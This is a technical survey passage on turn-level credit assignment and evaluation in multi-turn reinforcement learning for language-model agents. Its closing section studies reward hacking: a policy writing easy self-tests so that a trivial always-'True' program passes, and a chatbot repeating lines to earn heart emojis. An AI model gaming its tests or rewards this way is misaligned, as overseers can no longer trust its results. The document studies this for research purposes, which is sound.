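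MT-GRPO is hard to extend to longer tasks. Outputs at a given turn can be compared fairly only if they start from the same history, so the policy samples $G$ outputs at each turn before the last. A task with $K$ turns therefore needs $G^{K-1}$ rollouts, or 4,096 for five turns and groups of eight. Every rollout in the group must also have the same number of turns, although one question may need a single search and another three.

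### Learning to predict success

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, avoids this branching with a learned value function or critic, the separate model that GRPO replaced. It predicts the return from the history so far, $V(h_t)$. The change in its prediction provides credit for a turn:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}.$$

There is no next prediction after the final turn, so $\delta_T = r_T - V(h_T)$. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the surprises at later turns count towards the credit for an earlier turn.

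Suppose a critic that has learned from many questions predicts a 50% chance of success at the start, 80% after a good search and 20% after a bad one. With $\gamma = 1$, the four rollouts get these advantages:

| Rollout | Search, $\lambda = 0$ | Search, $\lambda = 0.9$ | Search, $\lambda = 1$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: good search, right answer | +0.30 | +0.48 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| 2: bad search, right answer | −0.30 | +0.42 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
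| 3: good search, wrong answer | +0.30 | −0.42 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| 4: bad search, wrong answer | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.20 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the signs are right, and most of the credit for the lucky answer in rollout 2 goes to the answer itself. But the credit for the search depends entirely on the critic, so a wrong prediction misdirects the update. With $\lambda = 1$, the search gets credit for the outcome again.

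Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Turn-PPO* that $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ were relatively stable for their agents. In a two-turn task, these values would still reward the bad search in rollout 2. They matter more in long tasks, where a surprise ten turns later has a weight of only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ before discounting.

PPO for language models usually treats each token as a separate step. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the critic's estimates less reliable in multi-turn tasks, because most steps add one token to the context but some add a whole page of tool output. Their version, Turn-PPO, treats a turn's complete output as one action and predicts the return once per turn. This also makes discounting practical, because a discount factor of 0.99 leaves about 90% of a reward's value over ten turns but only about 0.004% over 1,000 tokens.

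Turn-PPO was compared with GRPO and token-level PPO on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. GRPO training collapsed in three of five settings, including both Sokoban settings. In the two WebShop settings where it stayed stable, GRPO reached average rewards of 0.72 and 0.78, compared with 0.75 and 0.80 for Turn-PPO. On Sokoban, Turn-PPO scored 2.29 with the smaller model and 3.74 with the larger one, while token-level PPO scored 1.93 and 2.90.

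Li and colleagues attribute the collapses to noisy advantage estimates and to giving every turn the same credit even though some contribute more than others. They tried changing the normalization, removing the penalty for moving away from the initial model, and using more varied questions. None of these prevented a collapse, which ruled out some other explanations. But they did not change the credit rule alone. Turn-PPO also limits policy changes for whole turns instead of single tokens, which may account for part of its gain.

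The critic is the main weakness of this approach. It requires extra computation, and Li and colleagues found that small changes to the learning rate of either the policy or the critic could make training fail. The benefit of using a critic also varies. In the ALFWorld experiments by Feng and colleagues, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (54.4% against 72.8%) but slightly better with a 7-billion-parameter model (80.4% against 77.6%).

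Turn rewards can also be used with a critic. In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues had a judge score every turn of a search agent and added these scores to the PPO rewards. Average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 43.2% to 44.7%, and training became more stable. This gain is far smaller than MT-GRPO's, perhaps because PPO already assigns different credit to different turns.

### Comparing rollouts that reach the same state

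Feng and colleagues get turn-level comparisons without a critic or extra rollouts. Their method, group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO), looks for states that occur more than once in a group, such as the same page of search results in a shop. It then compares what happened after each action from that state:

$$A^S_{i,t} = \frac{R^{(i)}_{t:T} - \text{mean}}{F}, \qquad A_{i,t} = A^E_i + \omega A^S_{i,t}.$$

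The mean covers all visits to the same state, $F$ is either their standard deviation or 1, $A^E$ is the usual outcome advantage, and $\omega$ is a weight that Feng and colleagues set to 1.

In one of their examples, a shopper on a results page opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another rollout, the shopper goes to the next page and never finds the product. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.95 and that the purchase earns 1 and comes one step after opening the right item. The returns are then 0.95 for opening the right item, 0.86 for opening the wrong one and 0 for going to the next page. With $F = 1$, the credits are about +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60.

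Opening the wrong item still earns positive credit because the shopper recovered and placed the correct order. Only the discount separates the mistake from the right choice, so the two earn almost the same credit when the recovery is quick.

GiGPO would not help with the film question either, because all four searches start from the same state and comparing their returns produces the outcome advantages again. The method helps most when agents return to the same states, as they do in ALFWorld, where over 65% of the groups of matching states contained more than one visit. GiGPO raised the success rate there from GRPO's 72.8% to about 86% for the smaller model and from 77.6% to about 90% for the larger one. The extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration.

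If no state recurs, $A^S$ is zero and GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. This is likely in conversations, where two users rarely produce exactly the same history. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones, but that requires deciding which differences matter. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* joins all rollouts into one graph of states and credits a step for reducing the distance to the goal, so a useful step can earn credit even if its rollout later fails.

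### Credit from the probability of the right answer

A search for a known answer allows a more direct measure, which is whether the search made the model more likely to give that answer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, stop after each turn and calculate the probability that the policy would assign to the correct answer $y$ at that point. The turn reward is the increase in its logarithm,

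$$\text{IG}_t = \log \pi(y \mid h_{t+1}) - \log \pi(y \mid h_t),$$

where the log-probability is an average over the tokens of the answer. If a good search raises the average probability from 0.05 to 0.40, it earns $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. If a bad search lowers it to 0.04, it earns about −0.22.

Wang and colleagues normalize these gains and the outcome rewards separately, then give each turn the sum of its own normalized reward and all later ones. In the four-rollout example, the gains of 2.08, −0.22, 2.08 and −0.22 become +1, −1, +1 and −1. The totals for the searches are again +2, 0, 0 and −2, this time without a hand-written rule for what makes a search good.

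They trained search agents that could take up to ten turns and tested them on seven sets of questions. The score measures how many words the answer shares with the reference:

| Training reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The smaller model gained twice as many points from the combination. Wang and colleagues attribute this to groups in which every answer is wrong, which are more common with a weak model. The outcome reward gives no training signal in these groups, but information gain can still give a higher reward to the rollout that found better evidence.

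The middle row is not enough to support their further conclusion that information gain is not subject to reward hacking. With the larger model, information gain alone beat the outcome reward on the four sets of questions that require several facts, but did worse on the three sets of simpler questions. Even where the average is good, some searches may have raised the probability of the answer without providing evidence for it, for example by returning a page that just lists the right name among several others.

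The method also needs a known answer, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not suit open-ended requests. *InfoPO* removes this requirement by crediting a turn, such as a clarifying question, if the reply to it changes what the agent is likely to do next. But a misleading reply can also change what the agent is likely to do, so the change is not always an improvement.

### Continuing the conversation

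A clarifying question is worth little if the conversation ends there, and its value only appears in later turns. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score a reply by simulating what could follow. If $c_j$ is the conversation up to and including reply $j$, $f$ a possible continuation and $g$ the user's goal, the reward is

$$\text{MR}(c_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(c_j, f \mid g)\right],$$

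the average score $R^*$ of the whole conversation over its possible continuations. The score has three parts. One compares the result with a reference solution, another subtracts a penalty for length, and a judge supplies the third by rating how engaging the conversation is.

In the paper's main example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately writes the code and adds steps the user did not request, without saying so. Another reply asks which settings the user wants. A judge that rates only the immediate reply prefers the code. Both replies score zero when compared with the reference solution, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the reward includes two or three simulated turns, the question scores much higher, because the user's answer leads to a correct program.

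Wu and colleagues applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. For each conversation history, they ranked several candidate replies by reward and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones, or used the rewards directly in PPO. On document writing, rewards that included simulated continuations led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher engagement than rewards for the immediate reply.

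The researchers then had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Those who worked with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who worked with the original model. The result supports the training method as a whole but does not isolate the effect of looking ahead, because no group used a model trained on immediate rewards.

Simulating continuations takes a lot of compute, since every candidate reply needs its own simulated conversations. Wu and colleagues limit how many future turns they simulate and found two a good compromise. The method also depends on the simulated user. If the simulator answers every question patiently, asking questions looks more valuable than it would be with a person in a hurry.

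Continuing an interaction from the same point with different outputs is the most direct way to measure what a turn contributed. Zhang proves that if an experimenter restores the exact state before a turn, tries two outputs and continues both under the same conditions, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one output over the other. Restoring only the text may not be enough, because the environment may have changed in ways the text does not show.

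Zhang also constructs a case in which the same record of histories, outputs and rewards could arise whether an output helps or hurts. The construction relies on outputs that depend on something missing from the history. A policy in training chooses at random given the history, so over many rollouts its own data largely avoid this problem. The problem is more serious for a judge that assigns credit from old transcripts, where people or other systems made choices for unrecorded reasons.

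### Which methods need a known answer

The outcome reward may itself depend on an answer key. The table lists what each method requires in addition.

| Method | Additional requirement | Known correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and Turn-PPO | A critic | No |
| MT-GRPO | A score for every turn | Only if the scorer uses one |
| GiGPO | States that recur exactly | No |
| Information gain (Wang and colleagues) | The policy's probability of the answer after each turn | Yes |
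| InfoPO | The effect of a reply on the agent's next actions | No |
| CollabLLM | A simulated user and a score for whole conversations | For task success, but not for length or engagement |

For open-ended conversations, this leaves critics, judges and simulators, all of which are models that can be wrong.

### Correcting the credit afterwards

*C³* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) takes a more limited approach. It leaves the reward and the advantage calculation unchanged, then corrects credit that is clearly wrong. Its rules flag invalid tool calls and searches that repeat an earlier query. In one PPO run, 29% of the 63,511 tokens in flagged turns had a positive advantage, so training was reinforcing those tokens.

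For a flagged token with a positive advantage $A$, the method, also called C³, substitutes

$$\tilde{A} = -\kappa q A,$$

where $q$ is the severity of the fault and $\kappa$ the policy's average probability for the tokens of the action. Invalid calls and exact repetitions have severity 1, and near repetitions 0.5. If the policy repeats a query almost word for word with an average probability of 0.9, an advantage of +0.6 becomes −0.27. All other advantages stay the same.

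The same flags can also serve as a penalty in the reward. Jian and colleagues compared both uses on seven sets of search questions, with an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 47.79 |
| PPO with a penalty at the faulty turn | 47.10 |
| PPO with C³ | 50.20 |
| GDPO | 48.37 |
| GDPO with C³ | 49.23 |

GDPO, a method related to GRPO, normalizes each part of the reward separately. The penalty at the faulty turn slightly lowered average accuracy and made repeated searches more common. They appeared in 0.47% of answers, compared with 0.16% under plain PPO and 0.06% with C³.

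In PPO, a penalty also affects unflagged turns, because it lowers the return from every earlier turn and changes what the critic learns to predict. C³ affects only the flagged turn, which may explain its advantage.

On WebShop, PPO with the turn penalty peaked at 69.0% success, slightly above plain PPO's 67.4%, but later fell to 11.2% as the model began writing reasoning so long that it ran out of space before acting. PPO with C³ peaked at 70.8% and did not collapse in the same period. It is unclear whether the penalty caused the collapse, because the penalized faults did not become much more frequent during it.

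The margins of error reported for C³ cover repeated sampling of answers but not repeated training, and training runs can differ by more than one or two points. The result also depends on how $\kappa$ is calculated. When Jian and colleagues used each token's own probability instead of the average over the action, accuracy fell below that of plain PPO.

The main text describes the PPO and GDPO baselines as outcome-only, but according to the appendix, both include a penalty for the same faults. PPO adds the penalty to the final reward, while GDPO treats it as a separate component. The experiment therefore compares where the flags are used in training, and does not show how a model would perform without them.

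C³ also never restores credit to a useful turn in a failed attempt. If the bad search in rollout 2 were an invalid call, C³ would change its advantage from +1 to a negative value, but the good search in rollout 3 would keep its −1.

### How a turn reward can change the goal

A critic or a comparison between rollouts estimates how much a turn contributed to an existing reward. Adding a separate reward for individual turns changes the total that training maximizes, so it may change which policy is best.

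Suppose every good search earns 0.3 and a right answer earns 1. A policy that makes one good search and answers correctly 90% of the time earns 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 on average. A policy that makes five good searches but answers correctly only 40% of the time earns 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. Training would favour the second policy, although it is worse at answering questions.

Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they split rollouts into turns and trained on each turn separately. With turn rewards, these models often scored well on individual turns but answered correctly only 29.3% of the time, compared with 44.7% for models trained on whole rollouts with the same rewards. Splitting the rollouts explains some of this drop, since it also lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 33.5% when only the outcome was rewarded. But adding turn rewards raised accuracy in training on whole rollouts and lowered it in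 training on separate turns.

Wu and colleagues describe the same risk in multi-turn conversations. An assistant that helps with an article can earn high scores for a good introduction in one turn and a good conclusion in another, but the article may still be poor if the parts do not fit together.

Some turn rewards speed up learning without changing the goal. Let $\Phi(h)$ be a measure of progress, and let each turn earn the change in it. Over a whole attempt, everything in the middle cancels:

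$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)\right] = \Phi(h_{T+1}) - \Phi(h_1).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero for every finished attempt, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(h_1)$, which is the same for all attempts at the task, so the ranking of policies depends only on the outcome. With the critic's predictions from the film example as $\Phi$, a good search earns +0.3 and the answer after it −0.8, while a bad search earns −0.3 and the answer after it −0.2. The sum is −0.5 in both cases, but the policy gets immediate feedback on the search. A policy also can't collect extra reward by going back and forth, because it loses whatever it gained when it goes back.

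Information gain has part of this property. Before normalization, the gains add up to the total increase in the log-probability of the right answer, so splitting one useful search into three earns nothing extra. But the final probability differs between attempts, so Wang and colleagues also reward a policy for ending its research with strong evidence, even if it then gives a wrong answer. In their tests, combining information gain with the outcome reward produced much better answers, so the additional goal seems to have helped.

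Developers may also want the goal to change. CollabLLM penalizes length because users' time matters, and users may be better off with a slightly less accurate assistant that takes half as long. To find out which goal a model has learned, developers need to report the outcome separately from the turn rewards. In the example with five searches, the total reward rises from 1.2 to 1.9 while the share of right answers falls from 90% to 40%.

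## What multi-turn training improves and what it does not

Even when developers report the outcome separately from the turn rewards, they usually give a single success rate. That rate depends on two limits chosen by the tester: how many attempts the model gets at each task, and how many turns it may take in each attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, proposed a measure that states both. Pass@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds within $T$ turns. To estimate it, a tester runs a task $n$ times, counts the $c_T$ attempts that succeed within $T$ turns, and calculates

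$$\text{Pass@}(k,T) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_T}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With two successes in eight attempts, for example, Pass@(4,T) is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both succeed 30% of the time with one attempt. With eight independent attempts, the first model reaches 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, and the second stays at 30%. The turn limit can also hide differences between models. A model that needs three turns and a model that needs nine both succeed with a limit of ten, but only the first succeeds with a limit of five.

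A large $k$ helps show what a model can do at all, but it matters less to a user unless something, such as a set of unit tests, can pick out the successful attempt.

### Whether training adds new abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at single-answer problems to test whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes some solutions more likely but adds none, and suggested multi-turn interaction as one way past this limit.

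*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of that conclusion. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of them is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is almost 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise this chance, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already prefers. In their experiment, 15 more passes through the training problems raised Pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered Pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the original model had solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also attributes the losses mainly to problems that the original model rarely solves.

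Zhai and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an agent with a search tool. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions, allowing up to five searches and giving a reward of 1 for an exactly matching answer. They gave the original and trained models 64 attempts at each of 300 test questions. These included 100 maths problems without search and 100 comparison questions, which require two independent searches. The other 100 were bridge questions, such as what nationality a film's director is, where the second search depends on the result of the first.

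| Questions | Model | k = 1 (%) | k = 4 (%) | k = 16 (%) | k = 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search | Original | 42.5 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 84 |
| | Trained | 43.3 | 65.4 | 76.8 | 84 |
| Comparison, up to five searches | Original | 18.6 | 43.4 | 69.0 | 82 |
| | Trained | 27.8 | 60.3 | 79.8 | 86 |
| Bridge, up to five searches | Original | 36.3 | 53.5 | 67.5 | 77 |
| | Trained | 33.5 | 54.1 | 69.0 | 81 |

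The trained model's lead kept widening as $k$ grew only on bridge questions, where the model started slightly behind and finished 4 points ahead. This is the reverse of the single-answer pattern. On comparison questions, the lead peaked and then shrank. Results on the maths problems show that training on search did not change maths ability. They can't confirm the earlier single-answer result, because the training included no maths.

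The effect on bridge questions is small. The trained model solved five questions that the original never solved, and the original solved one that the trained model never did. If each of those six had been equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. At a checkpoint 150 updates earlier, the trained model scored 78%, so most of its lead appeared at the very end of training. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly will fail 64 times in a row about half the time, so 64 failures do not prove that a model is unable to answer it.

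The evidence that reinforcement learning works better than imitation is stronger. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model on expert trajectories for the same 200 questions, and it solved only 73 of the 100 bridge questions. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine that this copy missed and missed one that it solved. The imitating model also tried fewer search sequences, about 15 different ones per question, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the reinforcement-learning model. However, the expert trajectories followed a fixed template, so more varied examples might have done less damage.

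In all five newly solved questions, the original model had found a plausible first page but had not used it to make the right second search. Training seems to have improved how the model combined information across turns more than how it chose its first search.

Raising the search limit from two to five lowered the original model's single-attempt score on comparison questions from 31.6% to 18.6%, even though the model could have left the extra searches unused. For the model trained with a limit of five, the score fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%. The trained model was slightly behind with a limit of two, so its lead with a limit of five came from handling the higher limit better.

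### Training for the full budget

Kejian Zhu, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues studied the turn limit more closely in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four main tasks. In DeepCoder-MT, the model has up to ten turns to submit a program, see the results of unit tests and revise it. In BFCL, it calls software tools, and in InterCode-SQL, it queries a database. In FrozenLake, it has up to 70 moves to reach a goal on a small grid.

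At the full budget, the trained models continued to outperform the original models as the number of attempts increased to 128. This agrees with the result on bridge questions and extends it to more kinds of task. Neither study trained a copy of the same model on a single-turn version of the same tasks, so the contrast with single-answer training still depends on comparing different experiments.

Multi-turn training does not always help. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, a copy of Qwen3-4B trained on multi-turn examples scored 15.9 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, while one trained on single-turn examples scored 20.2. Each result comes from one training run. Multi-turn training may have done worse because supposedly correct labels for early turns contained poor decisions that caused mistakes later in the attempt.

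The advantage also depended on having enough turns. The 8-billion-parameter model had these results on DeepCoder-MT, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded:

| Training | 25% of budget | 50% | 75% | Full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.8 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| GRPO with the full budget | 31.5 | 54.5 | 60.8 | 66.5 |
| GRPO with BudgetMix | 45.5 | 59.8 | 64.6 | 66.8 |

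GRPO raised the score at the full turn budget by almost 10 points but lowered it at a quarter of that budget by more than 11. A developer who tested only with ten turns would see an improvement, but a user who allowed two or three would get a worse model. This reversal was common across both model sizes and all four tasks. At a quarter of the budget, the GRPO model scored below the original in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. At half the budget, it scored higher in all eight.

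Some tasks become impossible when the limit is too low. For example, a FrozenLake player 20 moves from the goal can't reach it in 17. But this does not explain the coding result, because every submission is a complete program and a model could in principle solve any problem in the first turn.

### How good the single turns are

To test whether trained models make better decisions at each turn, Zhu, Jin and colleagues put the original and trained versions of the 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations, half taken from the original model's attempts and half from the trained model's. Each model produced 16 possible next outputs per situation, and the researchers compared their average quality.

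Measuring quality requires a trustworthy score for a single turn, and only two of the tasks had one. For DeepCoder-MT, the score was the share of unit tests the submitted program passed. For FrozenLake, a program calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards and a discount factor of 0.95. If reaching the goal is worth 1, a move that leaves the player four steps away is worth 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, and one that leaves them six steps away is worth 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74. An intermediate tool call has no such value, because its usefulness depends on what the agent does with the result.

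The trained model chose the better next action in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake situations. It tended to be worse than the original model early in an attempt and better later.

On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 during training, while the average quality of single turns fell by 0.097. To track these changes, the researchers tested every checkpoint on the same 512 situations, all taken from the original model's attempts. A trained model might rarely get into some of those situations, so the training curve alone may exaggerate the decline in single-turn quality. The comparison of final models, which used situations from both models, shows the same pattern, but more weakly.

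The reward is a likely explanation, because a late success earns as much as an early one. Single-answer accuracy fell under a similar constant reward in the Tencent study by Liu and colleagues.

A good decision can receive a low score for its turn. A model with nine turns left may gain more from submitting a rough program and reading the test results than from working longer on the first version. The unit-test score does not include the value of this information. The FrozenLake score has a different limitation, because a model that makes mistakes may do better by taking a longer route away from danger than by taking the shortest path. With a tight budget, though, the model has fewer chances to benefit from either strategy.

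Zhu, Jin and colleagues also examined how success over a whole attempt can improve when single turns do not. On Terminal-Bench, the original model assigned the trained model's individual actions roughly the same probability as its own actions. But small differences add up. If each of 20 outputs is half as likely under the original model as under the trained one, the complete sequence is about a million times less likely. The gap in log-probability between the two models reached about 228 for the trained model's successful attempts, compared with 26 for the original model's. This calculation covers the full text of each response, including its reasoning, so the gap may partly reflect different wording rather than different decisions.

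### Recovery from errors

The trained model's advantage appeared after mistakes. The researchers injected an error just before the turn they scored. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the player further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a small language model altered the program so that it passed fewer tests. From these situations, the trained model chose the better next action 65.7% of the time in FrozenLake and 67.3% in coding. It also completed the task more often:

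| Task | Original, better next action | Trained, better next action | Original, completed after an error | Trained, completed after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT, ordinary situations | more often | 46.8% | – | – |
| DeepCoder-MT, after an error | less often | 67.3% | 22.9% | 38.5% |
| FrozenLake, ordinary situations | more often | 42.8% | – | – |
| FrozenLake, after an error | less often | 65.7% | 38.6% | 51.3% |

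The change in the share of better actions is the strongest evidence that recovery itself improved. The trained model also completes more tasks when it begins them from the start, so the completion rates are harder to interpret without the same figures for ordinary situations.

The researchers describe the injected errors as proxies for a model's own mistakes. A model may respond differently to real mistakes, which often follow from a misunderstanding that is still in its context, so the researchers also collected 191 failed tool calls that the original and trained models had made in BFCL. Given one turn to fix each call, the trained model corrected 41.4% and the original 27.2%. In one case, the trained model removed an unsupported argument instead of repeating the same call. This contrasts with the repeated wrong answers seen after single-turn training.

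Untrained agents have much room to improve at avoiding errors and recovering from them. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra, used as a judge, found at least one error in 79% of Qwen3-8B's attempts on BFCL and 96% on τ²-bench. Qwen3-8B later recovered from only about 19% of its erroneous steps.

Recovery is also linked to final success. Across 727 attempts that contained errors in *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Part of the difference may arise because errors in easy tasks are easier to fix. But the low figure for partial recovery suggests that one remaining error can block a task, so a test that counts corrected errors could overstate an agent's progress.

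Training a model to recover from errors can also improve its performance when it starts without one. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a model for operating computers that learned by imitating 8,577 recovery trajectories, without reinforcement learning. When it started without an error, its success rate within three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. The same amount of training on ordinary successful trajectories from the same workflows helped much less.

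### Varying the budget during training

BudgetMix, the remedy proposed by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, changes the turn limit but not the reward. During training, it randomly sets each task's budget to 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns. The prompt includes the total and remaining turns, and an attempt that runs out of turns receives no reward. All attempts in a GRPO group have the same budget, so the comparison within the group is fair.

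With a maximum of ten turns, the ten possible budgets are 1 to 10. A model that ignores the stated budget and always needs $t$ turns would succeed with probability

$$P(\text{budget} \geq t) = \frac{11-t}{10}.$$

The model's average reward would be 1 for solving the task in the first turn, 0.8 in the third and 0.1 in the tenth. BudgetMix thus rewards early success without an explicit penalty for later turns. Because the model is told the budget, it can also learn to use more turns when it has ten and to write its first program more carefully when it has only one.

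In the DeepCoder-MT row above, BudgetMix raised the GRPO model's score at a quarter of the budget from 31.5 to 45.5, slightly above the original model's, and kept the full-budget score at 66.8. Averaged over the tasks, models and algorithms, the gain over full-budget training was 7.5 points at a quarter of the budget, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters. Single-turn quality stayed level or improved slightly during training. The results table gives no margins of error, so the differences of about a point at full budget are too small to count as improvements.

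Assigning credit more precisely to each turn helped only in some cases. On FrozenLake, using the exact value of each move as a reward greatly reduced the problem with tight budgets. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from recurring states, and PPO, which uses a critic to predict success, also helped there. With a quarter of the budget, the 4-billion-parameter model scored about 38% when trained with either method, compared with 28.7% with GRPO and 30.3% for the original model. But the larger model scored 34.6% with GiGPO, almost the same as the original model's 34.0%.

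On DeepCoder-MT, where states rarely recur, GiGPO and PPO still performed worse than the original model at a quarter of the budget. Scores from a strong judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not help consistently across tasks either. BudgetMix, which needs no scores for individual turns, improved all three algorithms.

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) independently found that telling a model its budget is not enough to keep it within that budget. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where agents write code to carry out everyday requests in apps. Before training, the models completed only 19% and 37% of tasks within a stated budget of 36 turns. Rewarding task success alone helped, but the models still often exceeded the budget. Rewards that depended on the budget generally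 worked better, including with budgets not used in training.

Agents trained on three of the budget-based rewards made more tool calls per turn when they had fewer turns, about 1.9 with a budget of ten turns and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Agents trained only on success made about one call per turn whatever the budget.

Lamb and colleagues also compared ten ways of enforcing a budget. Cutting attempts off at the limit, as BudgetMix does, fell an average of 7.6 points short of the best method at each budget. Letting attempts continue past the limit but giving them no reward reduced the gap to 3.3 points. The model can then learn from the actions it took after going over the limit, although the longer attempts take more compute to generate. A reward of −1 for exceeding the budget usually kept agents within it most reliably, but the average gap was 6.0 points, perhaps because the agents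 became too cautious near the limit. BudgetMix might therefore improve if training let attempts run past the limit, but nobody has tested this yet.

These results come from small models. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found the same dependence on the budget with two other 8-billion-parameter models, one on FrozenLake and one on DeepCoder-MT, but much larger models may write good first programs even after full-budget training. The direct evidence on single turns covers only two tasks. In both studies, the prompt told the model how many turns it had left. Real systems may stop an agent without warning when it reaches a time or cost limit, and a model trained with a countdown may not prepare for that.

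### What to report beside final success

A multi-turn test should report results for several turn limits, including the one users will have. If the model doesn't know the limit, one long run is enough, because a success in the sixth turn counts for every limit of six or more. If the prompt states the limit, each limit needs separate runs, since the model may plan differently. Four limits with eight attempts each require 32 runs per task. Reporting Pass@1 as well as Pass@8 would show whether a low Pass@8 comes from worse attempts or from attempts that are too similar.

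A fair comparison of how well models recover starts them all from the same mistakes, because different mistakes need different repairs. In *PivotOPD* (2026), for example, every model continues eight times from each of 72 serious mistakes, and the tester counts how often it finishes the task within a given number of turns. One training method in that study improved recovery from 20 of the mistakes, worsened it for 4 and made no difference for 48, a variation that an average alone would not show. Including mistakes made by both the original and the trained model, as in the BFCL experiment, keeps the test from favouring either.

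Single-turn quality is worth reporting wherever a program can check it, even if the check covers only part of the task. It matters most when an action is irreversible. An agent can fix faulty code in the next turn, but it may not be able to recover a payment sent to the wrong person.

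## When an early turn can influence a later reward

When training passes a reward back to earlier turns, it can credit a good search for the right answer that follows. But it also reinforces an early output that only makes the later score easier to earn. Suppose a tutoring assistant writes a quiz and then receives a reward equal to the student's score. Training will favor easy questions, whether or not the student has learned anything.

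In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking. They define it as a policy earning a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary for that return but not sufficient on their own. A step in their sense ends with a reward or a response from the environment, so it corresponds to a turn.

Single-step reward hacking needs only one undesired output, such as a reply that flatters the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on a model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart emoji. In a live test with real users, the version with the strongest emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them. Giving this reward too much weight also taught the chatbot to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Each of these lines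 can earn a heart without help from an earlier turn, and anyone who reads a few replies will notice the repetition.

### Tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues study multi-step reward hacking with a two-turn coding task. In the first turn, the policy, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a short programming problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A fixed copy of the same model judges whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. In the second turn, the policy writes a program, and its main reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. A separate set of high-quality tests, not used in the reward, measures the program's actual quality.

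One of the problems is to determine whether a triangle is isosceles. Suppose the model writes ten tests that all use isosceles triangles and correctly gives "True" as every expected answer. The judge gives the tests full marks. A program that always returns "True" then passes all ten, though it would fail a fair set of tests. The easy tests earn nothing extra until a program runs against them, so the high return for this useless program depends on both turns.

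The weights in the reward favor this strategy. The test-quality score counts a tenth as much as the code reward, so passing one more test out of ten adds as much to the return as raising the test-quality score from its minimum of 0 to its maximum of 1. The code reward also subtracts 0.002 per character, which favors tests that a very short program can pass.

Suppose varied tests lead to a program that passes six out of ten, while easy tests lead to one that passes all ten. Leaving out the length penalty, the test-writing turn gets this credit:

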